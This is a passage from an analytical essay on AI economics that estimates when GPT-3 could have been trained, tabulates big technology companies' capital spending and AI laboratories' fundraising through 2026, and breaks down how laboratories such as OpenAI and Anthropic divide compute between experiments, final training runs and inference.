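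It is also possible to calculate when waiting gives an earlier result. Suppose a run would take T years on the chips a laboratory can afford today. If the laboratory waits t years and then spends the same money on better chips, the total time is:

total time = t + T ÷ 1.38^t

Waiting can make this total smaller than T only if T is more than 1 ÷ ln 1.38, or about 3.1 years. If speed is the goal, a run that takes a few months should start at once, because waiting would save money but delay the result.

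By this calculation, before about 2010 it was better to wait for faster computers than to start training GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* claims that global computing resources and scientific budgets would have allowed GPT-3 "decades ago". In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to sustain one petaflop/s, and at that speed training GPT-3 would have taken 3,640 days, or ten years. If supercomputers improved at the same pace as AI chips, a laboratory would have finished sooner by waiting 3.6 years, buying a new machine and training on it for 3.1 years. Machines in 2000 were hundreds of times slower than Roadrunner, so the claim could hold only if someone had combined computers all over the world, which would have been a formidable research project in itself.

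Other advances could have come sooner. Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips from about 2005, as Sevilla and colleagues note, and networks at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s. The chips were therefore available before 2012, though the large set of labelled photographs that AlexNet needed was newer. In the early 1980s, however, the obstacle was hardware. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, remembers implementing a neural network as a student after hearing a talk by Geoffrey Hinton. He ran it for about two days, saw no solution and gave up. By Branwen's estimate, a 2020 chip could do the same computation in less than a thousandth of a second.

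In 2017 Nvidia released the V100, the chip OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. But the first version held 16 gigabytes of memory, and GPT-3 is 500 to 800 gigabytes, so just storing one copy takes at least 30 chips. Engineers had to split the model across many chips and keep the chips exchanging results quickly. DeepMind had avoided much of this problem with AlphaGo Zero, because separate chips can play separate games of Go. Nvidia and Microsoft published widely used software for splitting models only from 2019, so a laboratory attempting GPT-3 in 2017 would have had to write its own. A rich company could have paid for that, but the work would have taken time.

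### Would GPT-3 have paid in 2017?

Estimates of the 2020 cost differ. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the whole development cost $4 million. Branwen gives about $5 million for the final run alone, at list prices. Yudkowsky used a figure of $12 million without explaining it.

Moving these figures to 2017 takes two adjustments. The first assumes that a dollar bought 2.6 times as much compute in 2020 as in 2017. The second is needed because a laboratory in 2017 would have had only the methods of that year, not those OpenAI later used to build GPT-3. Shulman cites OpenAI's finding, from image recognition, that the compute needed for a given result halves about every 16 months. Over 36 months, that is a factor of 2^(36/16), or about 4.8. Multiplying the two factors gives about 12.5.

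| Source of the 2020 figure | 2020 cost ($ million) | 2017 cost with 2020 methods | 2017 cost with 2017 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | 4 | 11 | 50 |
| *The Scaling Hypothesis* | 5 | 13 | 63 |
| Shulman and Yudkowsky | 12 | 32 | 150 |

The last column is probably too low, because language models improved faster than image recognition. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the $50 million would be closer to $240 million. Including staff costs would raise every figure.

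Alphabet could have afforded even $240 million, about 1.4 per cent of its research budget for 2017. For OpenAI, even $50 million was about six times its annual cloud bill. Whether the run would have *paid* depends on the value of having GPT-3 three years early. On the lower estimate, the early attempt costs $46 million more than waiting until 2020. Let p be the chance of success, as people saw it in 2017, and L the value of the three-year lead. The early attempt is worth making if:

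p × L > $46 million

The lead had to be worth more than $460 million to the company if the chance was 10 per cent, or more than $92 million if it was 50 per cent. At the pace Ho and colleagues found, both sums would be about five times as large. These sums look small next to the revenue AI companies have earned since 2022, but nobody in 2017 could have known what it would be. Even in 2022, Branwen predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT panicked them into doing so. He adds that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient website would become.

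A company that built GPT-3 early would also have had trouble keeping its lead. By 2022 several organisations had built their own versions, and Facebook was releasing one publicly. Rivals could have copied an early GPT-3 too, which lowers L. Google had already given rivals the Transformer by publishing it, and OpenAI built its business on it.

But a company could first have trained models for $50,000, $500,000 and $5 million, and paid for the $50 million run only if the loss kept falling along the trend line. The three smaller runs would have added about 11 per cent to the cost of the large one. If the trend had broken at the $5 million run, the company would have spent less than $6 million.

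A company that ran only small models might have underestimated the value of scaling. GPT-2 learned little from examples in its instructions, and Branwen suspects that it was too small to do so. Even so, the tests were cheap for the largest companies, which had a published reason to run them after the Transformer and Baidu's scaling study in 2017. There is a strong case that spending on these smaller scaling experiments between 2017 and 2019 met the definition of underinvestment. The case is much weaker for a full-sized GPT-3 in 2017, when companies could only guess at the chance of success and the value of being ahead.

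## Capital spending and laboratory funding since ChatGPT

In 2019 the largest technology companies could have paid for GPT-3 many times over, but none of them built it. ChatGPT persuaded them to spend more, though most took over a year to do so. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft (the *big four*) had about the same capital spending in 2023 as in 2022. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, nearly five times as much as in 2023.

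Capital expenditure by calendar year, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Total | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 32 | 28 | 155 | |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 41 | 154 | −1% |
| 2024 | 84 | 53 | 39 | 76 | 251 | +63% |
| 2025 | 135 | 92 | 72 | 118 | 416 | +66% |
| 2026 (company plans in October) | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 | +73% to +78% |

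The 2025 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly count by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. The figures for 2024, for Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2023, and for Microsoft in 2022 are calculated from his growth rates. The rest come from the companies' annual accounts. Those Amazon figures leave out finance leases, which were small in those years. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

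The building boom had hardly begun in 2023 outside Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, which raised its spending by 45 per cent that year. Meta cut its spending while it reorganised around AI, Amazon spent less on its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Google spent barely more than in 2022. Any easy gains that researchers found in 2023 therefore owe little to the boom.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the big four's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Google $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Their total for the first nine months was over $515 billion, so they must spend roughly another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December to meet their plans for the year. Those plans have grown from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft cut its plan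 by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

### Why the counts differ

Under a finance lease, a company gets a server or a building for most of its useful life and pays in instalments, so accountants treat it as a purchase with borrowed money. Microsoft acquired about $29 billion of its $118 billion in capital spending this way in 2025, so counting only cash payments would put the total at about $89 billion. Epoch AI counts only cash when comparing the money leaving a company with the money coming in, and adds new finance leases when measuring new capacity.

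Neither method includes ordinary rent. Meta, for example, owns a fifth of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost a total of $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald doesn't know whether even Meta's fifth will appear in its reported capex.

Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so the "first-quarter" capital spending of $45.2 billion reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) covers July to September. Mistaking the financial year for a calendar year shifts the figures by six months, which changes a yearly total by about 30 per cent when spending grows by 70 per cent a year.

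**Spending unrelated to AI.** AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's $134.7 billion in capital spending in 2025. Most of the remaining $38 billion went to satellites and the retail business, including warehouses and delivery vans. Google's data centres also serve its search engine and YouTube. Meta told investors in January 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business (Platformonomics, 2025). That business is advertising, which relies on AI to choose what people see, so it isn't obvious whether this counts as AI spending. The companies don't publish the share of capex that goes to AI, as Epoch AI points out, so any figure for "AI capex" is partly a guess.

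Estimates of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025 depend on which companies are included. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds Oracle to the big four and reports nearly $500 billion. MTN Consulting's *Hyperscale Market Tracker, 4Q25* covers a wider group and reports over $500 billion.

The estimates differ much less on growth than on the level of spending. MTN Consulting puts the rise in spending at 65 per cent in 2025, Fitzgerald at 66 per cent, and Epoch AI at 72 per cent a year from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2025. The growth rate also matters more than the exact level for judging whether money has flooded into the field.

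### Forecasts for 2027

Fitzgerald thinks the big four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for the largest cloud companies, according to the Italian outlet LaC News24. The rating agency Moody's expects the big four, Oracle and the AI chip rental company CoreWeave to spend a combined total of over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

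Larger forecasts mostly cover more companies. The forecast by the market researcher TrendForce includes the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expects capital spending of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Morgan Stanley's forecast of about $1.66 trillion, in *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026), covers specialised data-centre operators as well as the large cloud companies.

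Forecasters have tended to underestimate capital spending. In June 2026 the typical analyst expected the largest cloud companies to spend $920 billion in 2027, according to *AI弹药远远还没耗尽*, 龙's Chinese news report on Goldman Sachs research. Goldman itself expected $1.1 trillion, and $1.4 trillion in its most optimistic case.

The Swiss bank UBS expects growth in AI capital spending to slow in 2028. It estimates total spending at $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. UBS would revise these estimates if better algorithms sharply reduced the compute that AI needs. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether easy gains in AI research remain. A large enough discovery could make some of the planned data centres unnecessary, though cheaper AI might also attract enough new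 users to fill them.

### Money raised by the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and pay for it partly by selling shares to investors. Reports of these sales usually give the amount raised and the *post-money valuation*, which is the value of the whole company at the price investors paid, including the new money. If investors pay $1 billion for a tenth of a company, its post-money valuation is $10 billion.

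The main rounds since ChatGPT, in billions of dollars:

| Developer | Date | Amount | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2023 | 10, from Microsoft | 29 | unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | company |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | up to 40 | 300 | company |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 122 in commitments | 852 | press reports |
| OpenAI | November 2026, still open on 1 December | 15 of a planned 20 | 1,250 | unnamed sources |
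| Anthropic | September 2023 and November 2024 | up to 8, from Amazon | not published | company |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | company |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 13 | 183 | company |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 30 | 380 | company |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 65 | 965 | company |
| Anthropic | November 2026, share listing | 107.3 | 1,500 | company |
| xAI | May 2024 | 6 | 24 | company |
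| xAI | December 2024 | 6 | about 50 | company; valuation from unnamed sources |
| xAI | January 2026 | 20 | about 230 | company; valuation from unnamed sources |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | June 2026, share listing | 75 | 1,770 | press reports |
| Mistral | September 2025 | 2 | 14 | company |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. The money from SpaceX's listing also pays for rockets and satellites, and nobody outside the company can say how much of it will go to AI. Mistral, the leading French developer, is there for scale. Google and Meta don't appear because they pay for their laboratories out of their own profits.

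Anthropic's listing, the largest ever, raised $107.3 billion, with $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to a few large companies. About $2 billion of the total went to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who sold some of their own shares. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were for sale.

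The $1.5 trillion valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and investors paid only about 7 per cent of it. It includes shares that employees have yet to receive. Without those, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. By the beginning of December, the market value had fallen to about $1.4 trillion.

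The details of OpenAI's latest round are less certain, because nearly everything known about it comes from unnamed people. On 6 November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put the amount at $11 billion. Six days later, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cited a CNBC report of $15 billion. The round was still open on 1 December, according to *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian summary of Financial Times reporting. In September OpenAI had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut both figures when too few investors came forward, and it put off its share listing to the first half of 2027.

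Adding the laboratories' funding to the capex of the big four can count the same money twice. Google, Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD all bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, and Anthropic is a large buyer of computing power. Suppose Google invests $1 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it on renting Google's chips, and Google uses the rent to buy more chips. The $1 billion counts as both laboratory funding and capex, although it has bought only $1 billion worth of new chips.

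### How large is the boom?

World output was about $100 trillion in 2022 and is a little over $120 trillion in 2026, so the big four's capex has risen from about 0.15 per cent of world output to about 0.6 per cent. S&P Global (2026) reports that in 2020 Oracle and the big four accounted for 13 per cent of capex by companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Their share was 30 per cent in 2025, and analysts expect it to reach 52 per cent by 2028.

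Inflation explains little of the increase. American consumer prices rose by roughly an eighth between 2022 and 2026, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would be about $175 billion in 2026 prices. The planned total is more than four times that.

Adjusting capex for consumer prices doesn't show how much compute it buys. At the pace of improvement that Cottier and colleagues assumed, a dollar buys about 3.6 times as much chip performance after four years. If the companies had spent all their capex on chips in both years, 4.7 times the money would have bought about 17 times the compute. The true figure is lower, since buildings and power equipment don't improve as chips do. At Google, servers and networking equipment make up about 65 per cent of spending on technical infrastructure, and data centres the rest. Some of the extra money may also only raise the price of scarce parts. Moody's notes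 that buyers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers can make in 2027 and 2028.

The Apollo programme cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973. American prices have risen about tenfold since the mid-1960s, so that is roughly $260 billion in today's money. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, the big four spend that much in less than four months.

Price indices are unreliable for railways and other booms from long ago, so it is safer to measure each year's investment as a share of that year's output. Goldman Sachs did this in June, estimating that if the added investment in AI infrastructure reached 2 to 3 per cent of output, as in the railway and car booms, the largest cloud companies would spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027. By November it expected American spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach a yearly rate of $1.4 trillion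 by the end of 2027, nearly 4 per cent of the US economy, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*. That would be above the range for railways and cars, but the November figure counts more kinds of spending, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

The assets also differ in how long they last. A railway cutting lasts for generations, while Google expects its servers and networking equipment to be useful for about six years. An industry that buys mostly servers has to keep spending heavily just to maintain its capacity.

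### Why capex doesn't measure research effort

Large companies are now willing to pay for AI, whereas in 2020 Branwen could say they were not. Investors have become choosier. They rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in the same month that OpenAI struggled to fill a smaller round. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results, but the company kept its spending plans for 2026 and still expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

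Capital spending has also grown fairly smoothly, by 60 to 80 per cent a year since 2023. That is fast, but far from the sudden leap that would have counted against Christiano's argument. If research spending has followed a similar path, investment has risen in the way the argument requires.

Research spending may have followed a different path from capital spending, because capex mostly buys machines that many people will use for years. Chips that Microsoft buys in September 2026 may not run until 2027, and may then be used to write emails for office workers, train a model for OpenAI or test a new idea. The capex is the same in each case. The laboratories' fundraising is no better as a guide, since they can keep the money in the bank. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, nearly sixteen times its compute bill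 for the first half of the year.

Capex excludes salaries. If a company doubled its research staff and had them share its existing chips, its research effort would rise considerably but its capex would not change.

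## How much of the money pays for research

Estimating how much research the new chips support requires tracing their use from the data centre to the experiment, and each step is less certain than the one before.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute operating in the world at the end of 2025. The estimate starts from electricity. OpenAI has published the capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts gigawatts into *H100-equivalents*, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip:

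computing power = electrical capacity ÷ electricity drawn per H100-equivalent

The power needed per H100-equivalent depends on the mix of chips, because newer ones do more work per watt. Epoch AI's figures imply nearly 2 kilowatts in 2023 and about 1.1 in 2025, so OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI counted only the electricity for computing equipment. If the figure also covers cooling and the rest of the building, the estimate falls by up to 30 per cent, to about 1.2 million.

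Press reports of OpenAI's spending offer a check. If its stock of chips grew at a constant percentage rate through 2025, from about 390,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million, it averaged about 900,000, which would provide 7.9 billion H100-equivalent hours over the year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or about $2 per hour, roughly the usual rental price of an H100.

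OpenAI's share also depends on the world total. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but data centres need time to install them. About 16 million were running at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for the five developers with the most compute, each with an interval that should contain the true figure nine times out of ten. The last two columns show its central estimates as shares of the two possible world totals.

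| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (million) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% | 51% |

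The five therefore probably used less than half of the total, as Epoch AI says, but a six-month delay would bring them to about half. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes compute used by companies that pay for Google's own Gemini models. The estimate for OpenAI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might add 25 per cent to OpenAI's total, and at most 50 per cent.

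Smaller language-model developers and groups working on robotics, biology and image generation also do some research on chips outside the five laboratories. But many of those chips run finished models or choose what people see on Facebook and YouTube.

The leading laboratories' share of the world's computing power has been rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew faster still. If the two laboratories together held 20 per cent, and their computing power kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would hold 40 per cent after two and a half years.

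### How a laboratory divides its compute

Epoch AI estimated, from press reports of documents for investors, that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference for its users and about $5 billion on research and development in 2024. Research and development thus took almost three quarters of the compute spending. By 2025 the two amounts were roughly equal because ChatGPT had gained so many users, though Epoch AI reports that the research budget still grew to a projected $9 billion.

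The research share of Anthropic's compute spending went up. Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's share-listing documents that training, research and internal use took at least 52 per cent of the compute bill in the first half of 2025 ($1.20 billion of $2.33 billion), and at least 66 per cent a year later, when the bill was almost four times as large. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had. It was therefore probably giving up some immediate revenue to keep chips for training and research. However, "internal use" could include staff using Claude for office work.

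Spending on buildings does not seem to have come at the expense of research, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. The big four's capital spending rose by 66 per cent in 2025. OpenAI's research compute budget was projected to rise by about 80 per cent that year, and Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But both companies have been unusually successful at raising money, and Google and Meta, which own far more chips, don't publish comparable accounts.

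Spending is still rising quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion, or about 42 per cent, went to research compute. Another $2.7 billion went to inference and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. During parts of 2025, research compute accounted for 45 per cent of spending at MiniMax and 59 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Staff, including sales people and managers, accounted for another 15 per cent at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai.

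### What the final training runs cost

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run for each model OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025, to separate spending on final runs from spending on experiments.

The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. Values near the middle of these ranges give:

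63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.10 = about $390 million

Everything else, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, cost roughly another $100 million. The total is about a tenth of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu did the same for MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For most models they had an estimate of the number of calculations in the final run, and they turned it into money with a formula:

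cost = calculations ÷ (a chip's top speed per hour × fraction of top speed achieved) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in ordinary training and that an hour of chip time costs $1.50 to $3. The most expensive combination of these assumptions costs almost five times as much as the cheapest, so their results are rough.

Most of this guesswork is unnecessary for two open projects, because their developers kept records of the chips they used. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the development of Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses Moshi, a spoken conversation model, using logs from its developer, the Paris laboratory Kyutai.

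| Developer or model | Period or project | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | whole project | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |
| Moshi | whole project | about 3 million chip-hours | under 4% |

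Final runs took less than a quarter of the compute in every case, from an American company with a budget of billions to a small laboratory in Paris. Denain and Wu expected companies that copy the leaders to need fewer experiments and therefore spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern. MiniMax does, but its share would be only about 12 per cent without its Hailuo video models.

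Moshi's low figure probably comes from its novelty. Total compute for the speech model, a new kind of system, was about 40 times that of its final run, compared with about 6.5 times for the ordinary text model Kyutai also had to build.

Olmo's developers had spent about half of their compute on development in an earlier, simpler project. Morrison and colleagues say the share rose to 82 per cent because modern training has so many stages. Experiments took 68.5 per cent of the compute in Olmo 3's first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and over 91 per cent in the later stages, such as reinforcement learning. The increase could mean that researchers have used up the easy gains and need more trials for each improvement. But it could also have happened while gains were still easy, because reinforcement learning on this scale gave researchers many new things to try, and trying them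 takes compute.

The size of final training runs is also a poor guide to changes in research spending. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

### OpenAI's research spending in 2024

For 2024, OpenAI reported $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, which pays for experiments. Its accountants were spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it put the full research bill for 2024 at $2 billion. The bill would be $1 billion if the cost was not spread at all, and $3 billion if it was spread over three years.

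The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. The GPT-4.5 run cost $130 million if every number in its estimate is at the bottom of its range, and about $1.2 billion if every number is at the top. Adding $100 million for the other models gives a total of $0.2 billion to $1.3 billion.

| $ billion | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Research compute | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
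| Less final runs | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| **Left for experiments** | **2.7** | **4.5** | **5.8** |
| Inference for users | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total compute bill | 5.8 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Experiments as a share of the bill | 47% | 66% | 74% |

OpenAI therefore spent an estimated two thirds or so of its compute bill on experiments, and the share was probably at least half. The low and high cases are unlikely because each would require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction.

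The table does not account for some sources of error. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter's figures were projections. The inference line leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. If that equalled the $1.8 billion OpenAI spent on inference, the share for experiments would fall to 52 per cent in the central case. The experiments line is what remains after subtracting the other lines, so it includes training models that OpenAI never released and generating text for use as training data, which are not strictly experiments.

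Generating data can take a large share of the computing. The Allen Institute for AI used another 4.9 million chip-hours to generate data for Olmo 3, which are not included in the 82 per cent for experiments. Measured by estimated carbon emissions, which account for the slower chips used, generating data was about a sixth of the total. If it is counted as production, the share for experiments falls to 68 per cent.

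The money paid for fewer calculations than these figures suggest. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers look for bugs. Even well-planned runs waste time. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model spent about three quarters of their time waiting for other chips to generate the model's answers.

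OpenAI had 11 to 15 per cent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025 and used about half of it for research and development. If nine tenths of that half went to experiments, as in 2024, OpenAI's experiments used roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the world's AI compute.

The calculation for all five developers assumes that the three without published figures resemble OpenAI and Anthropic. If the five have 38 to 51 per cent of the world's AI compute, use 50 to 66 per cent of it for research and development, and spend 77 to 90 per cent of that on experiments, then their experiments take between 15 and 30 per cent of the world's AI compute. Treating capital spending as research spending therefore overstates spending on these developers' experiments at least threefold. Even 15 per cent is far too much to fit the claim that almost nothing is left for research once the data centres are built.

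### Exploring and tuning

Even if all of these figures are right, researchers may still be missing easy gains. Experiments on large models may mostly adjust a known design, for example by trying different learning rates or mixtures of training data, so laboratories could be spending billions on experiments while leaving unusual ideas untested.

Olmo 3 partly supports this objection. Its developers used a standard Transformer. Morrison and colleagues describe the development work as searches for good settings, tests of data mixtures, failed runs, and *ablations* (removing one part of a system to see whether it matters). Much of this is tuning, although some trials involved newer reinforcement learning methods.

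Kyutai recorded 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a more adventurous project, not counting those for the text model. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated that design and tuning took 71 per cent of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14 per cent, and ablations and safety tests 11 per cent. They couldn't separate design from tuning. When they sorted the compute by stage, early exploration of new designs took 25 per cent.

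Nobody knows whether OpenAI's share is close to 25 per cent. At $2 an hour, its research budget for 2024 would have rented about 300 times as many chip-hours as Olmo 3 took, and a company at that scale may spend its money quite differently from a small laboratory. But even if only a tenth of the $4.5 billion went to exploring new ideas, that $450 million would be more than a hundred times the $4 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for the hardware cost of developing GPT-3. If OpenAI underfunds exploration, it does so relative to what exploration could return, not in absolute terms.

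Tuning can also produce easy gains. In 2022, DeepMind compared different settings, work an accountant would have classified as tuning, and discovered that leading laboratories were training their models on too little data.

Compute is also a misleading measure of how many ideas a laboratory tries. In the Moshi project, 13 per cent of the runs used 89 per cent of the compute, and 19 long runs used 30 per cent. By contrast, 42 per cent of the runs took less than one chip-day each and added little to the total. Most of those small runs were for debugging and minor adjustments, but a test of a clever idea could be just as small. Easy gains by definition take little compute to test, so a laboratory could use much of its compute for tuning and still try hundreds of new ideas with the rest.

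The companies' accounts don't show how much they explore, or how often they repeat one another's experiments. Epoch AI adds OpenAI's figures for "training" and "research" together because it doesn't know where the company draws the line between them. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and users. In their list of data that laboratories could safely publish, Cunningham and colleagues ask for spending on experimental compute by area of research and over time. Those figures could show, for instance, whether the share for new model designs has shrunk since 2022.

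Research budgets now also pay for AI systems that do part of the research. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. The published accounts don't separate the cost of running these agents from the cost of experiments. If this use keeps growing, a laboratory's research compute could rise sharply while the number of models it trains for experiments stays the same.

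## Counts of researchers and papers, and what they work on

Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and OpenAI had 375 that February, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had 5,300, according to share-listing documents cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 in early 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. On average, Anthropic's staff has tripled every year and OpenAI's has a little more than doubled.

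*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, adds estimates for 2025, which come mostly from market-research companies.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | | Pasricha |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | | Pasricha |
| End of 2024 | | 940 | | IBTimes UK |
| Autumn 2025 | 7,400 | 2,300 | 6,700 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
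| Early 2026 | 4,500 | | | Business Chief |
| September 2026 | | 5,300 | | IBTimes UK |
| End of 2026 (plan) | 8,000 | | | Business Chief |

The figure of 7,400 for OpenAI must be too high, or the company would have lost almost 3,000 people within months. The market-research companies don't publish their methods, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned against their higher numbers. Based instead on press reports collected by Epoch AI, the post's estimates of staff growth are 1.7-fold a year for OpenAI and threefold for Anthropic. Its own estimate for DeepMind is 1.4-fold. Press reports also have gaps, so when revenue figures are more recent than staff figures, Epoch AI assumes that the staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

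Epoch AI estimates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Staff numbers have grown more slowly, so computing power per employee rises each year.

### Staff who are not researchers

Only a small share of the people these companies want to hire would do research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorts the jobs that leading laboratories advertised in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of open jobs at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 open jobs in chip development were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 open jobs, about 50 of them in research.

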